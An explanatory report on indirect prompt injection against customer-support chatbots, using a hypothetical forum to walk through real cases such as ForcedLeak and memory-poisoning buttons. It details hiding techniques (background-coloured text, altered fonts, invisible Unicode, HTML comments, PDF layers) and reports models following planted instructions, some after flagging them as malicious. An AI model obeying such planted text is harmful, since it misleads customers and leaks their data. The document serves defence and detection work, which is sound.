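Ordinary businesses, not only criminals, try to plant recommendations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to get into AI assistants' memory, the notes an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. They could get ready-made code for the buttons from public tools marketed as a growth hack.

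These were real attempts, but Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Microsoft explicitly presents its worst outcomes, such as a small business putting its reserves into cryptocurrency on an assistant's advice, as hypothetical. The instruction also reached the assistant as the user's own message after a click, rather than through content such as a forum post.

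The motive carries over to help centres. If legitimate companies will do this to strangers' assistants, one of them might well do it with an account on a competitor's forum. Kaya and colleagues' water-bottle experiment tested this kind of attack. The customer would get a biased recommendation, which is a fairly small loss, and the company paying for the chatbot would lose a sale.

Microsoft warns that once an assistant has learned to trust a site, it may also trust the comments and forum posts that users write there. A help-centre assistant trusts the company's site from the start, because its job is to treat that site as the authority.

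#### Dangerous advice

The evidence is weakest here. Fast Company reports that researchers typing into the chat got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to list places to acquire dangerous chemicals. The test shows that a shopping assistant can produce such text, but not that an instruction planted in a review could make it do so for someone else.

In a hypothetical version for Brindle, a forum reply makes the assistant tell customers to turn off their router's firewall. A customer does so, believing it's a normal step in fixing her connection, and leaves her home network exposed. The advice is hard for her to spot as bad because it looks like good support advice. Bad advice from the assistant of a company that sells heaters or medical devices could injure someone.

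### Whether talk alone can do much harm

A chatbot that only talks can still do harm, though less than it could if the customer didn't decide whether to call, click or buy. Each victim has to be persuaded separately, has a chance to notice that something is wrong, and may get the money back. But the cruise customer spoke to a knowledgeable representative and noticed nothing until the next day.

The company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), which Fast Company summarises, the airline's chatbot made up a discount policy, and a customer bought full-price tickets because he expected a partial refund later. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity outside its control. A Canadian civil tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

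The ruling doesn't settle what would happen with passage C. It's a single tribunal's decision about a mistake the chatbot made without outside interference. If a customer called 555-0142 and lost her savings, Brindle could argue that a criminal had caused the loss. She could reply that Brindle had chosen to use strangers' posts in its official answers. Both arguments seem reasonable, and a court's view might depend on whether Brindle knew about the risk and did anything about it.

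The ruling is more clearly relevant if the planted instruction makes the assistant promise something in Brindle's name, such as a refund up to a year after purchase. A customer who relied on that promise would be in almost the same position as the customer in the Air Canada case. Brindle would then have to honour the promise or fight claims from people who had done nothing wrong.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) appears to describe the research on the Dark Sourcery campaign. It reports that most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted didn't see the problem as theirs, since nobody had breached their systems. Google classed such reports as outside the scope of its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", as a model's answers vary from one query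 to the next. A company could hardly call the problem somebody else's if its own chatbot gave out a wrong number from its own forum.

### Assistants that can read customer data

The best demonstration at this level is ForcedLeak, an attack that the security firm Noma Security found in 2025 in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents. Agentforce works with Salesforce's customer database, which companies use to keep track of sales leads. It worked as follows:

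1. Someone fills in a Web-to-Lead form, a public form on a company's website for people who are interested in its products. The planted instruction goes in the description field, which accepts 42,000 characters.
2. The form's contents go into the company's customer database as a new lead.
3. An employee later asks the agent about that lead, which is a normal part of the job.
4. The agent reads the description and follows the instruction. In Noma's test, it told the agent to send out a list of the company's leads with their email addresses.

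To guard against the last step, Agentforce had a list of approved web domains and wasn't supposed to send data to any others. But the registration of one listed domain had expired, so an attacker could buy it and receive the data there (Dataconomy, 2025). Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* describes how the researchers wrote realistic employee requests to trigger the attack.

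This was a researchers' test, not a criminal attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* says Salesforce had put fixes in place by 8 September. The company secured the expired domain again and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, but these fixes don't stop an agent from following an instruction in a lead. Salesforce called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

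Agentforce could leak a whole list because it was working for an employee who had access to all of it. A help-centre assistant talks to customers, and a well-built one can look up only the signed-in customer's records. In a hypothetical leak on Brindle's help centre, a customer signs in and asks about her refund. The assistant looks up her order and address, but its search also retrieves a planted reply containing an instruction to build those details into a link. If she clicks the link, the attacker's server records the details. Each conversation exposes one customer, but the same reply could expose every customer who asks about a refund.

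AI assistants used by support staff may be the bigger worry. Many support teams have an AI tool that summarises tickets. A ticket, like a Web-to-Lead entry, is text from a stranger that an employee's assistant will later read. If that assistant can search all customer records, an instruction planted in one ticket might expose far more data than one planted in a forum reply could.

Unit 42 also found a personal website whose visible copyright notice included an instruction for AI systems to reveal a company's contact data.

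### Assistants that can act

Unit 42's observations are also the most direct evidence that people try to misuse an assistant's tools. Its researchers found websites with planted instructions to make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, and send $5,000 to an account through an online payment service. The instructions were addressed to any AI agent that visited, and Unit 42 presents no evidence that an agent ever paid.

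Unit 42 argues that attackers are now actively using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. That seems a fair description of what they are trying to do, but less so of what they have achieved. The most elaborate example in its report is a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked on a real ad-checking system. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce something irrelevant, and one page contained an instruction to write the word "cabbage" millions of times. Quite a few of the people who wrote these instructions were probably joking or trying to annoy companies that scrape their sites.

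Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, so an instruction to delete a database counts as critical wherever it appears. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the total. For a company with a support chatbot, that grading overstates some risks and understates others. An assistant with no access to a database can't delete one. An instruction to change a customer's email address sounds minor but could be serious if the assistant has a tool for it.

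Suppose that Brindle's assistant can issue refunds, edit account details and send emails. The refund tool may not attract a forum attacker much, because refunds normally go back to the card that paid, which belongs to the customer in the conversation. Brindle would lose money, but the attacker wouldn't gain any. He would gain more from the account tool, by planting a reply that instructs the assistant to replace the customer's email address with his while it deals with her question. He could then have a password reset sent to himself and take over the account. The attacker could also have the assistant email her the number 555-0142 from Brindle's own address. She might keep the message and call the number weeks after staff had deleted the post.

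All of this is hypothetical, and a company can make it much harder by having the customer confirm each change. She can decide not to call a strange phone number that the assistant gives her, but without a confirmation step she has no chance to refuse an account change, which might happen in the background while she reads a normal answer about her refund.

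## Hidden text and why reading the source misses it

Passage D on the Brindle forum contains the same sentence as passage C, but readers of the thread can't see it. A customer who notices passage C may report it, and a moderator may then delete it. If the visible part of passage D is a real tip about the reset button, the reply looks harmless, so it will probably stay up longer and reach more people.

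### Three versions of the same post

A post on a help centre exists in three versions:

- The *source view* is the stored markup, meaning the words together with the codes for their formatting. A moderator can open it in an editor, and a filter can scan it.
- The *page view* is what a browser displays after applying the formatting.
- The *model input* is the text that software extracts from the post and gives to the model.

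In most posts, the source, the page a reader sees and the text the model receives all contain the same words. Hidden text makes them differ. Passage D might have the tip in black and the sentence about 555-0142 in white, on a forum with a white background. The source contains both sentences and a code for the colour. The browser draws both, but a reader sees only the tip. The scraper removes the formatting codes, including the colour, as it does on every page, so the model receives two plain sentences with nothing to mark one of them as hidden.

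This trick is much older than chatbots. Website owners were using white-on-white text to influence search engines 25 years ago, according to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026). Its use against language models dates to March 2023, according to *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), which describes a tool that compares a document's text with its appearance. That month, a researcher named Riedl put white text on his own web page, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated false information about him.

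The table shows what each version contains when someone hides a sentence with one of the main techniques.

| Technique | Source view | Page view | Model input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the background colour | An ordinary sentence with a colour code or style name | Blank space | The sentence |
| Tiny type | An ordinary sentence with a size code or style name | Nothing, or a thin line | The sentence |
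| Off-screen placement | An ordinary sentence with a position code or style name | Nothing | The sentence, though some PDF tools drop it |
| Text under an image or box | An ordinary sentence near another element | The image or box | The sentence |
| Text set not to display | An ordinary sentence with a code or style name | Nothing, not even a gap | The sentence, unless the software applies the page's styles first |
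| HTML comment | The sentence between comment markers | Nothing | The sentence if the model gets the raw post, but usually nothing if it gets extracted text |
| Alt text (an image's written description) and metadata | The sentence in an image tag or an information field | Normally nothing | Depends on which fields the software keeps |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Nothing in most editors | Nothing | Character codes that the model may or may not decode |
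| Altered font | The sentence | Different, harmless words | The sentence |
| Hidden PDF layer | Unreadable without special software | Nothing | Depends on the software |

Two assistants that use the same file can give their models different input. A PDF, for instance, can store content in layers, and its author can switch a layer off. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, ignores text in a switched-off layer or outside the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT could read both. A company that checks a customer's PDF with one tool may therefore miss text that its assistant receives through another.

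### Why the sentence looks normal in the source

In the source, passage D is a sentence about where to ask for a refund, in a thread about refunds. To tell that the text is hidden, a moderator reading the source has to find its colour code and know the background colour.

The colour code that hides the text may not be in the post. Websites usually keep their formatting rules in a separate file, called a stylesheet, and a post may contain only the name of a rule. A name such as "note-2" doesn't show that the rule makes the text tiny or moves it off the screen. If an image covers the sentence, the image is a separate element and may be some distance from the sentence in the source.

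A filter can read far more posts than a moderator, but most filters look for known patterns. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) tested pattern matching on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anyone with an account can report a bug. They compiled 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched a month of posts for them. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Of those false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack.

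Brindle's customers presumably discuss prompt injection less often than programmers do, so its forum might produce fewer false alarms of that kind. But a phrase list would also miss passage D, which tells the assistant to recommend a phone number without using any of the usual phrases.

Nakibly and Babo then used software to extract the hidden text from each post and language models to classify it. After they discarded the projects' own templates, the stronger model labelled 1,019 of the remaining posts as attacks. The researchers checked every one and confirmed only 32. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a different category. The model saw only the post's title, the hidden text and a little background such as the project's name, and many innocent notes to a project's own AI tools are worded like commands.

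Hidden text also appeared in 3.4% of the GitHub posts studied, not counting routine markers from automated tools. Most of it was notes to human editors and leftovers from templates. Hidden text would probably be a stronger warning sign on a customer forum, where people have less reason to leave such notes, but a filter that looked only at the wording wouldn't detect that the text was hidden.

### Characters with no visible form

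Some hidden text is invisible in the source view too. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. There are two common ways to write a message with them. One uses a pair of zero-width characters as 0 and 1, with eight for each letter, so a 12-character message becomes 96 invisible characters. The other uses the Tags block, a second copy of the basic Latin characters that virtually no font displays, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). A moderator's editor also uses a font to display text, so the message is usually invisible there too.

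*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* notes that security researchers have documented several leading models reading hidden text since 2024. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often this happens by giving five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a different answer.

With no hint about the encoding and no tool for running programs, the models followed the invisible instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. With a programming tool but still no hint, the rate was 0 to 11%. The rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations, but only when the model had the tool and the system prompt explained how to decode the characters.

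A forum customer can't write in Brindle's system prompt, and a support chatbot rarely needs to run programs, so invisible Unicode currently looks weak against help centres. Models newer than the five tested may decode the characters more readily. The technique also seems rare in practice. Nakibly and Babo examined the README files of two million popular GitHub projects and decoded all 1,797 stretches of invisible Unicode by hand. Only one contained an instruction for an AI agent reading the page, an instruction to praise a particular contributor's work.

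Nearly all the others were legitimate, such as parts of emoji or of Persian and Arabic spelling. Deleting every zero-width character would damage both the emoji and the spelling. Graves recommends removing the Tags block and suspicious zero-width sequences instead.

### HTML comments, where the source is the better view

An HTML comment is a note in the markup, such as a developer's reminder, that browsers never display. Moderators who read the source usually miss hidden text, but they can see an instruction planted in a comment that they would miss by looking only at the page.

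Whether the assistant receives the comment depends on how its software retrieves the post. A scraper that keeps only the text of a page will usually drop the comment, but a connector that copies the stored post may keep it.

In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does with such a comment. They used a "skill", a document that tells an AI agent how to do a task, in this case formatting code. At the end of the skill, they added a comment with instructions to look up passwords and send data to an outside address. When asked to format some code, both models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, proposed actions from the comment. After the researchers added a short prompt telling the models to treat skills as untrusted, both models reported the hidden instructions instead of proposing those actions.

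This shows that the attack is possible, but a test of two models and one request gives little evidence of how often it works. Skills are also supposed to contain instructions for the agent, so a model has more reason to obey a skill than a forum reply.

GitHub provides better evidence that people try this on a real site. Nakibly and Babo scanned about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They confirmed 2,281 posts with HTML comments addressed to AI agents. Two-thirds of these were projects leaving notes for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million posts. (They searched these posts only for HTML comments, so the count leaves out other techniques. But in the front-page documents, where they looked for four techniques, 105 of the 107 projects with text for AI agents had hidden it in a comment.)

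Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks were in bug reports, usually after a believable description of a fault. In one case, a maintainer of Google's Gemini command-line tool would have seen an ordinary report about a crash. A hidden comment underneath contained instructions for the project's AI agent for finding duplicate reports to copy an access key somewhere it could leak.

The researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models in a test environment. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments from the input.

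In a bug tracker, as in a support forum, strangers describe faults and the company's AI reads what they write. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still up unchanged, and seven of the eight that had disappeared came from one person who had posted them in their own projects. Some maintainers may have known about an attack and left it in a closed report, but many probably never saw it.

### Which techniques a customer can use

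How a customer can hide text depends on what the site's editor accepts. Nakibly and Babo explain that GitHub strips the style codes from a post, so nobody can use them to make text white, tiny or off-screen. The same post may still hide text on another site that keeps the styles. GitHub also allows mathematical formulas, which can include a colour command that lets an author write in the background colour. The researchers found white formulas in 29 of the two million projects, but none contained text for an AI agent.

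HTML comments remain in the raw text of a GitHub post, and invisible Unicode works everywhere. Attackers on GitHub have apparently settled on HTML comments because they are easy to write and too common to stand out.

Other kinds of editor should differ in fairly predictable ways:

- *A comment box that accepts only plain text* rules out styles and fonts, and it would display a comment's markers as ordinary characters. Invisible Unicode could still get through.
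- *A forum editor with simple formatting codes* is closest to GitHub. Much depends on whether it deletes HTML comments when it saves a post or only leaves them out of the page.
- *A community article editor* may let trusted customers edit the HTML directly. If it keeps their style codes or style names, most of the techniques in the table become available.
- *An uploaded file* doesn't go through the text editor at all, and a PDF contains its own colours, fonts and layers.

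These are inferences from how the formats work, and each product has its own filter and settings. A company can check its own editor by using each technique to post a harmless sentence from an ordinary customer account, then comparing the source, the displayed page and the text its assistant receives.

A customer may not need any special technique to hide text if the site folds long posts behind a "read more" link. Few readers would expand a long reply to read the end, but the assistant would probably receive all of it.

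### Altered fonts and PDFs

Fonts allow an author to replace one text with another. A font file contains a drawing of each character and a table for finding it. In TrueType, a common font format, software finds the drawing by adding an offset to the character's code:

position of the drawing = character code + offset

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains the attack with the characters "3" and "a". In its example, the code for "a" is 97 and its offset is 100, which add up to the position of its drawing, 197. The code for "3" is 51, so if someone changes its offset to 146, the sum is also 197 and every "3" looks like an "a". The model still receives the stored character, "3". *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes test papers in which an instruction to an AI reviewer looked like a copyright notice or other harmless text.

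Xiong and colleagues tested whether models would pass on content hidden this way when processing a page or document. Success rates for a company slogan reached 70% in PDFs and 47% in web pages. For political content, they reached 63% in PDFs and 20% in web pages. Repeating the hidden text raised the success rate from 10% for a single copy to as much as 50% for many copies. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method doesn't depend on the model, because the extraction software doesn't use the shapes of the letters.

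A PDF can include its own font, which a forum post normally can't. PDFs are also hard to check because their text is stored in drawing commands that few moderators would open. Many companies would run a filter on the extracted text instead.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested how well detectors find instructions hidden in PDFs. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid instructions in 9,774 of them, using white text, tiny type, off-page placement and similar methods. On a test set with 973 such files, Meta's PromptGuard filter caught only about 25% from the extracted text. The researchers' own detector, which used the drawing commands as well as the words, missed two and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

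The paper argues that extraction throws away the evidence that text was hidden. The results support this only in part, because detectors that used the drawing commands without the words also did poorly. Another text-only detector got a perfect score, but it had learned to recognise leftover markers from the program that generated the files.

Even the combined detector did worse than guessing on messages spelled out as acrostics. It rated the file with the message as more suspicious than a harmless version of the same document in only 42% of pairs. All the files were artificial, so the figures don't measure how many hidden instructions a filter would catch in customers' real uploads.

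### How common hidden instructions are on the web

The largest count so far comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

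The search produced 31,206 matches. The team checked them, partly by grouping similar ones, and confirmed that 15,387 were instructions to AI systems, spread across 11,722 pages. So about half the matches were false alarms, even on the open web.

More than half of the confirmed cases, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, which are details a server sends along with a page. Another 1,996 were in structured data (descriptions of a page for search engines), 675 were in comments and 221 were in other metadata. Browsers don't display any of these as part of the page.

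The remaining 4,608 instructions were in ordinary page elements. When the team loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that failed to load. Overall, about 87% of the 15,387 instructions were not visible.

The table shows how often authors used each technique on ordinary page elements.

| Technique | Instructions | Hosts |
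|---|---|---|
| Colour too close to the background | 2,397 | 54 |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 | 37 |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 | 131 |
| Type of one pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 |
| Element one pixel wide or high, or smaller | 851 | 27 |
| Set not to display | 281 | 18 |
| Cut off by clipping or masking | 108 | 9 |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 | 3 |
| Fully transparent | 20 | 3 |
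| Moved far off the page | 20 | 5 |

The counts add up to 8,726 for 2,703 hidden instructions, so each instruction was hidden with about three techniques on average. Some of the labels look too broad. The colour test counted any contrast below 4.5 to 1, a common minimum for accessible design, but a careful reader can still make out text slightly below it. Text outside the visible part of the window turned up on 131 of the 139 hosts with hidden page elements, such a large share that the test may also have caught text a reader could scroll to.

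#### How much of it customers wrote

The 87% figure mostly describes what website owners do, because customers can't write HTTP headers. Hiding is also common outside the headers, since 92% of the instructions still present in ordinary page elements were hidden, but owners wrote most of those too.

In the Common Crawl part of the study, Khodayari and colleagues sorted 12,075 instructions by who wrote them. Site operators wrote 9,731, and people who posted job advertisements, marketplace listings and similar content wrote 2,124. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from user comments or posts.

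But those 220 were spread over 81 hosts, more than a quarter of the 285 hosts with any instruction. Counting hosts gives a better idea of how many sites have the problem, because an operator can put the same text on thousands of pages at once, while a user typically leaves one comment.

Some of the 220 may not have been attacks. Across the whole study, 8,894 instructions were meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense, 4,093 were meant to protect content from reuse, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. The team found some of these bot tests on forums. Another 1,521 were meant to influence an AI system's output about a product, person or source, and passage D is closest to this group. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential data.

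#### What a search for phrases leaves out

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised spelling, in images or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and many companies keep their support forums on such pages.

The search terms shaped the results too. The study found that 99% of the instructions told the model to abandon its current task, but many of the search phrases were ways of saying that. An instruction like passage D, which fits the assistant's normal job, probably wouldn't have matched any of them. The study therefore can't show whether such instructions are rare or hard to find.

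### Whether models follow the text they receive

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They chose 100 different ones, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise those pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which makes 5,200 trials, or 1,300 per format:

- *Plain text*, with the HTML removed. The model followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials.
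- *HTML*, with the markup intact. The rate was 1.1%.
- *A snapshot*, a structured description of the page as the browser renders it. The rate was also 1.1%.
- *The raw response*, including the headers. The rate was 0.2%.

The researchers attribute this to extraction, which removes the signs that text was hidden. In HTML, the markup shows that a sentence is in a comment or styled to be invisible, which may make a model less likely to follow it. In plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article. Most help-centre assistants work with extracted text, so the highest of the four rates is the most relevant to them.

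Part of the difference is simply due to length. HTML is much longer than plain text, and 20.3% of the HTML trials failed because the page didn't fit into the model's input. Excluding those trials raises the HTML rate to about 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. But in the completed HTML trials, the planted sentence was also a smaller part of a longer input, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the visible markup. The snapshots were shorter and failed in only 3.5% of trials, which fits the researchers' explanation, although a snapshot may also leave out some hidden text.

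Small open models followed the instruction in 8% of the plain-text trials, compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Commercial models such as GPT pointed out the planted instruction in about 25% of all their trials, and small models in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

Summarising a web page differs from answering a support question in ways that could make passage D more effective. A help-centre assistant receives a few short chunks, so a planted sentence makes up a larger share of its input than it would in a whole page. Most of the instructions in the study also asked for something obviously out of place, such as a list of random numbers in the middle of a summary, whereas a phone number for refunds is what the customer asked for. Finally, the study used whatever text site owners and users had written, while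 the water-bottle experiment used the best of several versions.

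## Editorial review of the page as customers see it

A company can try to keep planted instructions out of its assistant's index altogether by having an editor approve each customer's post before it enters the index. The editor reviews the post as customers see it. The post can still go up on the forum straight away, but the assistant can't use it until the editor approves it.

This works for passage C on the Brindle forum. An editor opens the thread, finds a sentence that tells the assistant which phone number to recommend, and rejects the post. It fails for passage D because the editor sees only a sensible tip about the reset button and approves it, so the white sentence about 555-0142 goes into the index with the tip.

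Besides looking at the page, the company has to make sure that the model receives only the text the editor saw. Reading the source wouldn't help much.

### Two ways to match the model's text to the page

Brindle could build the index from the displayed page:

1. Software opens the post in a browser with the site's own formatting, unfolds any folded sections and takes a picture.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, reads the picture.
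3. An editor checks the resulting text against the picture, corrects any misread characters, and approves or rejects the post.
4. The system stores the approved text and cuts only that into chunks. The original markup never reaches the index.

Passage D loses its white sentence at step 2, even if nobody suspects anything.

Alternatively, Brindle could keep the extracted text and compare it with the page:

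1. Software extracts the post's text with the same tool that the assistant's index uses.
2. It also takes a picture of the post and reads it with OCR.
3. If the extracted text contains words that the picture doesn't, the software holds the post and highlights those words for an editor.
4. An editor reviews the other posts as displayed, and the system indexes the extracted text of those they approve.

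It matters that step 1 uses the assistant's own tool, because a check with another tool could approve a file from which the assistant's tool extracts different text. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between page and text and ran them through 16 PDF-processing systems. Every mismatch worked on at least one system, but different systems often extracted different text from the same file.

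Reading the text from the displayed page with OCR protects better against ways of hiding text that nobody has thought of yet. But OCR mistakes can end up in answers, and a misread digit in an error code could send a customer to the wrong fix. Comparing the original text with the displayed page keeps the exact wording, but can miss hidden text. Comparison is probably more practical for ordinary forum posts, while the displayed page looks like the better source for customers' PDFs.

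Liu and Ming call reading pages as pictures the strongest defence for PDFs, provided that a company applies it consistently. Their results for Google's Gemini 3 show why consistency matters. Through Google's programming interface, 12 of the 25 mismatches reached the model's answers. None did in the web chat, apparently because it reads pictures of the pages, even when the researchers padded the files to 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the attack on the last page, 21 of the 25 worked. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long files to save money, and users get no sign of the switch. A help centre that used this method would have to exclude from its index any file too long to process as pictures.

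### PhantomLint

Murray's PhantomLint, from August 2025, automates the comparison. It goes through a document one block of text at a time:

1. It checks whether the block resembles an instruction to an AI system, by matching it against ten phrases typical of hidden text in CVs and academic papers.
2. If so, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and reads a picture of that area with OCR. (With a larger area, a visible copy of the same words nearby could make the hidden ones seem visible.)
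3. It lists the words in the block that OCR didn't find. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports a hidden instruction.

Murray created 26 test documents that covered nine hiding methods, and PhantomLint flagged all of them. It also flagged all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, mostly CVs and academic preprints, and correctly did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. To measure false alarms, Murray ran it on the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It wrongly flagged three (0.092%), two because OCR had trouble reading non-English letters and one because it had trouble reading very small type.

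The perfect detection score shows little about how well PhantomLint detects instructions worded differently from those on its list, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like the listed ones. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The writers may have removed the text before Murray downloaded the papers, or the tool may have missed some.

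For a help centre, the bigger problem is step 1. Passage D doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so by default PhantomLint would probably never compare it with the page. A company could skip step 1 and compare everything, which should catch passage D. But the 0.092% false-alarm rate would no longer apply, because an OCR mistake anywhere in a post could then cause a false alarm. Support posts are full of model numbers and error codes, where OCR easily confuses a zero with the letter O.

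The running time seems acceptable. On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took about 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the other set, which was mostly short CVs. At 44 seconds each, 10,000 forum posts would take about five days. For PDFs, Liu and Ming offer a scanner as a quicker first pass. It checks the file's structure for anything that could make page and text differ, and averaged under 0.3 seconds per file, compared with over 20 seconds for taking pictures and running OCR.

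#### Asking the browser instead

Web posts can be checked with less computation, without OCR. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a tool that reads the final style of each piece of text from the browser, after all the stylesheets have taken effect, so an innocent-looking style name can't disguise how the text is displayed. However, the prototype focuses on transparency and tiny type and doesn't calculate colour contrast, so it would miss the white text in passage D.

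Khodayari and colleagues used a more thorough version to count hidden instructions. They waited 30 seconds for each page's scripts to finish, measured the contrast, and checked which element the browser placed on top at the text's position. The last check reveals text under an image.

Some systems remove hidden text automatically. The system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can strip hidden text, off-screen text and invisible characters before it indexes a page, while keeping the visible text. This saves editors time, but a filter removes only what its rules cover. Liu and Ming tested a PDF extractor advertised as having such filters, and text hidden by eight of their 11 methods still got through. If a filter removes text silently, Brindle also wouldn't find out that someone had tried to attack it.

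#### What a comparison can miss

OCR can read some text that people can't. Murray found that it picked up almost-white letters on a white background, so the picture and the extracted text match and the post passes. PhantomLint reduces this problem by blurring low-contrast areas before reading them. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit the same difference between OCR and human reading by putting very small or faint text where people rarely look. With either method, the simplest remedy is to show the editor the exact text that will be indexed, in ordinary black letters, beside the picture.

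Word order is harder to check. A PDF can store its words in a different order from the one on the page. If a customer uploads a PDF with a table of phone numbers for refunds and sales, an extraction tool that reads the cells in the stored order might pair the sales number with refunds, even though the page and the extracted text contain the same words. PhantomLint would not detect this error because it checks only for missing words.

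A hidden addition can also be very short. Liu and Ming found that one commercial service, Kimi K2.6, dropped most hidden paragraphs but often read a few hidden characters at the end of a visible code. A single hidden digit could change a phone number. Catching it requires a character-by-character comparison, which is also more sensitive to OCR mistakes.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that Brindle's forum has 10,000 posts, of which five contain planted instructions. A detector catches 90% of malicious posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

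malicious posts caught = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only four or five of the roughly 104 flagged posts, about 4%, are malicious. There are about 2,000 harmless posts for every malicious one, so even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most flagged posts are harmless.

How much this matters depends on how Brindle handles flagged posts. If it rejects them automatically, the assistant loses about 100 potentially useful posts. An editor could easily check all 104 in an afternoon, but an editor who reads only those posts won't see what the detector missed. If the detector's chances of catching each post are independent, it has only a 59% chance of catching all five.

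A rate of five in 10,000 may well be too high. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions from user comments or posts on 127 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, although most of those addresses aren't support forums and the search missed some instructions. If the true rate is lower, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

Many current detectors also have false-alarm rates above 1%. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of web pages that were identical except for a planted instruction, usually taken from a live website. The researchers also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table applies some of the results to Brindle's 9,995 harmless posts. The share of attacks caught is estimated from the paper's accuracy and false-alarm rates.

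| Detector and format | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | False alarms at Brindle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | About 97% | 14.3% | 1,431 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | About 80% | 4.0% | 403 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | About 98% | 1.35% | 135 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | About 94% | 7.4% | 740 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it flagged about one in seven harmless pages. The rate could be even higher on a help centre, because its pages contain many legitimate instructions.

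BrowseSafe-Guard did much better on HTML than on Markdown, a simpler format that keeps less of the markup. That is a reason to run a detector on the original post, before extraction. But BrowseSafe-Guard's training pages came from the same collection as its test pages, so it might do less well on a forum outside that collection.

### An automatic quarantine

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested a filter that works without an editor. It acts later than approval does, after the search has ranked the pages but before the model receives them. Each page gets a risk score:

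risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here, r is the page's relevance to the question, a measures signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords or copied text, and i is the likelihood that the page contains an instruction. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently on highly relevant pages. The researchers fitted b and the β weights to example data, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The system withholds any page that scores above about 0.974 and replaces it with the next acceptable page from the top 100.

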